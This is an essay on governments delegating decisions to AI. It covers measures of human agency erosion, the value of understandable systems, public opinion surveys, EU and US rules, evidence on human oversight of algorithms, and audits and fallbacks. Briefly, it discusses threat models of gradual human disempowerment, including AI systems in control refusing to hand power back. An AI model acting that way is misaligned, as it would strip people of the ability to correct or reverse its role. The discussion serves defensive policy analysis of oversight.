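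The argument also assumes that AI will replace people in nearly every role. Past automation eliminated many jobs but created others, and if people remain essential to a large part of the economy, they will keep much of their bargaining power. Even if they lose it, the loss may not be permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost both its influence over the future and every realistic way to regain it. They stress that delegation alone doesn't establish this, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect these protections to weaken, but a less convincing case that all of them would fail.

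### How to notice in time

People might not notice a slow loss of agency. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes ways to measure it that build on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle an outcome by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

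A planning committee that decides by majority shows what these measures can pick up.

| Committee | Members needed to decide | Minimal coalitions | Of these, all human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Three people | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In the second committee, people still hold a majority of the seats, but they can decide without an AI system only if all three agree. The other nine of the ten minimal coalitions include at least one AI system. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. The third committee is a case of human disenfranchisement: the AI systems have no vote, but the council has removed two people because software now does their work.

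Their third mechanism, agenda control, is harder to see. Suppose the original five members choose a site for new housing after software has reduced 40 possible sites to two. The vote count would look the same as before, although the members may never hear about the 38 sites the software ruled out. An auditor would have to examine the rejected sites as well as the final vote to detect this.

In the model, agency is completely lost when a single minimal coalition decides everything. An ordinary dictatorship also meets this condition, with one person as the whole coalition, so auditors need to know who is in the coalition to distinguish rule by AI from dictatorship. The measures are easier to apply to a committee with written rules than to a ministry where influence is informal.

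In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs: how often people override a recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. He recommends watching the trend across many decisions. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to estimate how a new model would affect human decision-making.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse delegation to AI. AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and it might cost too much to remove systems that everything else depends on. The last two can arise with ordinary software. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and preserve the expertise and institutional knowledge they would need.

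A benefits office could do this by working without its software for one week a year. If staff once decided 400 claims a week by hand and now manage 90, the government would learn that it was losing the ability to return to manual decisions before it needed to do so. The drill would delay some payments, so the office would have to choose the week carefully and protect urgent claims. Some tasks, such as assigning television channels, could never be done by hand. For these, the equivalent would be to make sure a second team could run the computation with different software.

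## Weighing the trade-off in different societies

If a government pays staff to practise skills that its software has replaced, it spends money every year to guard against a failure that may never happen. To decide how much to spend, it needs some idea of what human understanding is worth. Part of its value is practical, because people who understand a system can find its errors sooner.

### What it is worth to find errors early

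Suppose a system improves on the human baseline by an amount g each year. In any year there is a probability p that a serious error begins, and the error then does harm L a year for the T years until somebody finds it. An error that begins this year will cost L × T in all, so the expected net value of a year's operation is

g − pLT.

This example compares an opaque system with a less effective one that people understand, using invented values of 0.05 for p and 500 for L.

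| | Opaque system | Understandable system |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain | 100 | 60 |
| Years until someone finds an error | 8 | 1 |
| Expected yearly harm | 200 | 25 |
| Net value | −100 | 35 |

The opaque system does better in any year when nothing goes wrong, but the understandable one is worth more on average. The opaque system would break even if people found its errors after four years, and it would be worth more than the understandable one if they found them in less than 2.6 years. It would also be the more valuable system if it failed less often. With a 1% chance of a serious error each year, it would be worth 60 even if errors lasted eight years.

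Agencies will rarely know p well enough to rely on such a result. A system with a 5% yearly chance of a serious error has a 60% chance of running for ten years without one, compared with 90% for a system with a 1% yearly chance. Ten years without a serious error are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

The calculation also does not account for who is harmed. A net value of 35 could combine small savings for a million taxpayers with ruin for a few hundred families. It also assigns no value to self-government itself, so a system that a town voted for and one that a ministry imposed would rank equally if their totals matched.

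### Why a system can suit one country but not another

The countries with the most to gain from delegation may also run the greatest risk, because a state that is slow to decide claims may also be slow to notice mistakes. Suppose two countries adopt the same benefits software, with the same p and L as before. In the first, a competent office already decides claims within a week, so g is only 20. In the second, families wait two years for an answer, so g is 100. If both countries take two years to find an error, the expected harm is 50 a year in each, which leaves the first with a net loss of 30 and the second with a net gain of 50. If the second country takes six years instead, its expected harm rises to 150 and it has a net loss of 50.

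How quickly a country finds errors depends on its courts, journalists and auditors as well as on the software. As Robodebt showed, even an error that anyone can understand may last for years if nobody with the power to stop it does so. An opaque system might do less damage in a country where outsiders can demand the data and test the system than a simple one would in a country where newspapers are afraid to criticise a ministry.

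The trade-off also depends on who controls the system. Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, writes that a few technology companies control almost every stage of AI development, with minimal public oversight. A ministry that rents a model from one of them may be unable to inspect it or to keep an old version when the company changes it. A large state can negotiate for these rights more easily than a small one. Whoever controls the system also decides what counts as an error, and a ruler who uses it against his opponents will not count the harm to them as one.

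Finally, people can limit the harm a system does to them if they can leave it. A borrower whom one bank misjudges can try another, unless both use the same scoring agency, but a refugee who must stay in an assigned canton can't leave. Leaving is also easier for some people than for others. In a district with bad school software, wealthier parents can pay for private schools. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that such departures can weaken protest, because the people who leave first are often those who would have complained most effectively. Their leaving reduces the total harm, but the families who remain may wait longer for a fix.

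### What people say they would accept

Public support for AI in government depends heavily on the question asked. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. NBC Washington reported that 51% of Europeans and 75% of respondents in China were in favour, while 60% of Americans were opposed. Support reached 66% in Spain, according to The Next Web. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) put opposition at 69% in the UK, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany.

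With about 250 people per country, each national figure could be off by about six percentage points by chance. The question also combined two proposals, so someone who wanted fewer politicians could say yes without caring much about the AI.

Support is much lower when surveys ask separately about AI helping politicians and AI replacing them. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) analysed answers collected in November 2024 from 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan, who rated two uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" averaged 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan. "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" averaged 1.40 and 2.21. Nearly four in five UK respondents gave the second use the lowest rating, and almost half gave it to the first. The word "robots" may have put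 some people off, but it can't explain the low ratings for the first use, which didn't mention robots.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs international consultations on AI, asked 1,103 people from 69 countries to suppose that AI decides more accurately than people. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, but only 8.4% wanted another person to do so, which suggests that many dislike having anyone decide on their behalf. The participants were internet users on a paid research platform, and two thirds were under 35, so the percentages don't represent any country's population.

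Europeans also resist AI authority at work, even when told to assume the AI makes no mistakes. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) reports an October 2025 survey in which 3,010 adults in ten countries chose between a flawless AI boss and a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes. Overall, 90.3% preferred the human, with national figures between 84% and 95%. People might feel differently about a tax office than about a boss they see every day. An earlier edition of the survey found 77% support for using AI to optimise city traffic, according to Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational “AI divide”*. Drivers seldom know who times the traffic lights now, so they may feel they would give up little by handing the job to AI.

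*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) found that people in less democratic countries accepted AI more. It combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with an index that rates democracy from 0 to 10. A country five points higher on the index scored about two thirds of a point lower on acceptance, or about a quarter of a point lower after allowing for age, education, income and familiarity with AI. The relationship also held without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt.

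Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque government may come to expect fewer explanations. Alternatively, people with worse officials may have more to gain from software. Their comparison of national averages can't distinguish between these explanations, and the survey was about AI in general, not AI in government. In some countries, respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their rulers promote.

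### What changes people's minds

Experiments can show which features of a system matter to people by varying one and keeping the rest the same. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the UK short descriptions of tax, welfare or bail decisions, some made by officials and some with AI. When the description stressed efficiency, trust in government rose, but people felt they had less control. Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply when the description stressed that nobody could follow the system's decisions, that the government could no longer do without it, or that citizens could not challenge it.

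Wuttke and colleagues describe a "failure by success," in which early gains encourage governments to use AI more widely and the public notices the drawbacks only later. The experiment suggests that people would object once they noticed. But it didn't follow anyone over time, and after ten years of faster tax refunds, citizens might react less strongly than people reading about a risk for the first time.

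Safeguards can increase support. Pickering and colleagues describe an earlier British experiment by Horvath and colleagues, in which people preferred AI-based public services that were accurate and transparent and offered an accessible appeal. Support fell when private companies took part. In a German experiment summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people considered AI more legitimate when it supported human decisions than when it replaced them, and consistently rejected fully autonomous decisions. People seem to want much of what Danaher and Vredenburgh argue they are owed, although those who say in a survey that they want an appeal may find it harder to use one.

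### Trust in AI or distrust of politicians

Support for AI in government could reflect confidence in the technology or disappointment with current leaders. In a 2019 survey, a quarter of respondents in seven European countries preferred AI to politicians for guiding national decisions. A comment in the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) suggested that growing mistrust was probably the reason.

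The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* seems to fit this explanation, reporting that 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But this comparison can favour chatbots simply because trust in politicians is low. CleanTechnica's *study suggests people trust ai more that government and social media* (2026) reports that only 37% agreed when the organisation asked whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Only about 34% trusted the companies that build the chatbots, which would matter if those companies supplied AI to the government.

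Pickering and colleagues found no sign that people who trust their government least are the keenest to replace it with AI, as we would expect if distrust of politicians were the main cause. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were slightly more willing to let AI decide, and in the UK trust made no significant difference. In both countries, people who trusted the government more were also more supportive of AI that assists politicians. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, found Germans sceptical overall, and Pickering and colleagues add that people with populist views, who tend to distrust political elites, shared that scepticism. They may see AI as another tool of the elite.

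Distrust may still matter in some circumstances. *Ad Machina* proposes that Americans will be more willing to hand decisions to AI when the party they oppose is in power. People who support AI for that reason would want to stop using it once their own party won, so their support is a weak basis for a lasting arrangement.

Voters can also behave differently from survey respondents. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of respondents would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions and politicians the rest. But it also describes Tama, a city of 150,000 near Tokyo, where the "AI mayor" campaign lost support in successive elections and received only 516 votes in 2022. Many things affect local elections, so the result doesn't measure opposition to AI alone, but it does suggest that people can approve of an idea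 in a survey without being very committed to it.

### Why a favourable survey is not consent

Even if 60% of a country's adults supported letting an opaque system make welfare decisions, the people subject to those decisions might oppose it. In a sample of 1,000 people that included 50 benefit claimants, a survey would show 57% support if every claimant objected and 60% of the others approved. Asylum seekers might not be in the sample at all.

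Survey respondents who approve of an AI system are approving only a description of it. They don't choose its objective, see the contract with the supplier or learn what happens to someone the system misjudges, and they can't withdraw their answer two years later. A parliamentary vote after public debate can partly make up for this, because it creates a law that people can challenge and amend. Even then, on Estlund's account, the majority owes the claimants a justification they could reasonably accept. On Raz's account, popularity can't give a system authority if following it doesn't help people act on their own reasons.

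A government could have good reason to introduce an AI system that the public opposes. People might reject the system because they falsely believe that officials rarely make mistakes, or because they will never need the service it improves. But the government would still need to persuade people, since officials who dislike a system and citizens who distrust it can both make it work badly.

### European rules and an American alternative

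People who disagree about using AI often agree that it should be regulated. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found strong support for regulation in all of them, regardless of trust in government.

The European Union imposes duties on the organisations that build and use AI, and also gives individuals a right over automated decisions. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest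 the decision. Public bodies are more likely to use the third exception, so people's protection from automated government decisions depends largely on what each national parliament authorises.

Because of the word "solely", an obvious way around the rule is to have an employee approve every result. The SCHUFA judgment makes this harder by treating a score as the decision when the lender nearly always follows it. But a court has to establish how much the score influenced the lender, and an applicant who receives a letter signed by a bank employee may never suspect that the score was decisive.

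The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the reviewer's job. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many that assess claims for public benefits, examine asylum applications or score credit. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on them, disregard their output and stop them. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

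These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, Europeans have to rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

The United States has no equivalent general law and leaves much of the work to courts and industry regulators. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares the results in two fields. The first is criminal sentencing, where some judges see a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the score as long as it didn't determine the sentence, and required written warnings about its limits. The court could not verify the program's method because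 the company treats it as a trade secret. Defendants can't inspect the program either, even though research has found it only marginally better than untrained volunteers at predicting reoffending.

The second field is medical devices, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 products using AI by early 2025. Manufacturers must provide evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling a device. Afterwards the agency collects reports of harm in a public database and can order a recall. Rost rates accountability as "strong" for medical devices and "strained" for sentencing. These are one researcher's ratings, but they suggest how much accountability can vary within the same country. Courts consider the software only when a defendant appeals, while the FDA has specialists, evidence and the power to act before anyone sues.

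### Do human reviewers correct algorithms?

The European rules and the Wisconsin judgment both rely on a person who can overrule the software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They find it hard to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and they often override it when it is right. Oversight can then make matters worse by making a faulty system seem safe and shifting the blame from the agency that bought it to the caseworker who approved the decision.

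*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. People tended to improve on the AI's results when they were better at the task to begin with, and to make them worse when the AI was better. This is a problem for the usual compromise, in which a government adopts software because it outperforms officials and then asks those officials to correct it.

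Reviewers also differ greatly in how well they use the power to override. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, while the other 10% did better. A rule that gives every official the same power to override will therefore allow some valuable overrides and many harmful ones.

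Many people hope that a human would notice if an AI discriminated. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. In the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found in one experiment that participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from software or a human expert. But this pattern was absent when they tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits affair. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, this alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

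Human review can work when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score for each family. A technical fault once caused the software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although they hadn't been warned. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, information that a reviewer who sees only the score and a button to approve it doesn't have.

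Average accuracy is also an incomplete test because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose reviewers override 100 of 1,000 benefit refusals, 40 correctly and 60 wrongly, for a net increase of 20 errors. If a wrong refusal makes a family homeless and a wrong payment costs the state a few hundred euros, the 40 corrections may still prevent far more harm than the 60 mistakes cause. In bail cases, where a wrong release can lead to violence, overrides with the same error rate might do more harm than good.

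### Audits, expiry dates and a way back

Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. This could prevent some bad systems, though it can't reveal errors that appear only in use.

An audit can find patterns that a reviewer looking at one file can't see. An auditor might submit invented cases, compare error rates between groups, or follow up a sample of refusals to see whether they were right. Rost notes that no American body systematically collects reports of errors in sentencing software. A public database like the FDA's would let a lawyer in one state discover that a program had already failed in another. Auditors also need to be independent of the agency they audit. If the agency chooses them, pays them and decides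 whether to publish their findings, they may be less thorough.

Publishing an audit doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A law could do so by authorising a system for three years, after which it would lapse unless parliament renewed it in the light of a new audit. Errors can begin at any point in the three years, so if the audit always found them, they would last 1.5 years on average. In the earlier illustration, the opaque system's net value would then rise from −100 to 62.5, well above the understandable system's 35. If each audit found an error only half the time and nobody else noticed it, errors would last 4.5 years on average, and the value would fall to −12.5. The benefit of an expiry date therefore depends on how reliably the audits find errors. The cost of the audits would also reduce both of the opaque system's values.

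Renewal is a real choice only if the government still has the skills to manage without the system. A parliament that must either renew a flawed system or stop paying benefits will renew it. The supplier will know this and can raise its price.

A fallback can be cruder than the system it replaces, so a government need not keep a complete second bureaucracy, which would cancel much of the saving. A benefits office could continue last month's payments while staff handle urgent changes by hand. A school district could reuse last year's timetable, and a transplant service could return for a while to a simpler ranking. Each option would be less accurate or less fair than the software at its best. The government would have to write the procedure into law and keep enough trained people to run it. It would also have to decide in advance who may order the switch, because the minister who championed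 the software may be slow to admit that it has failed.
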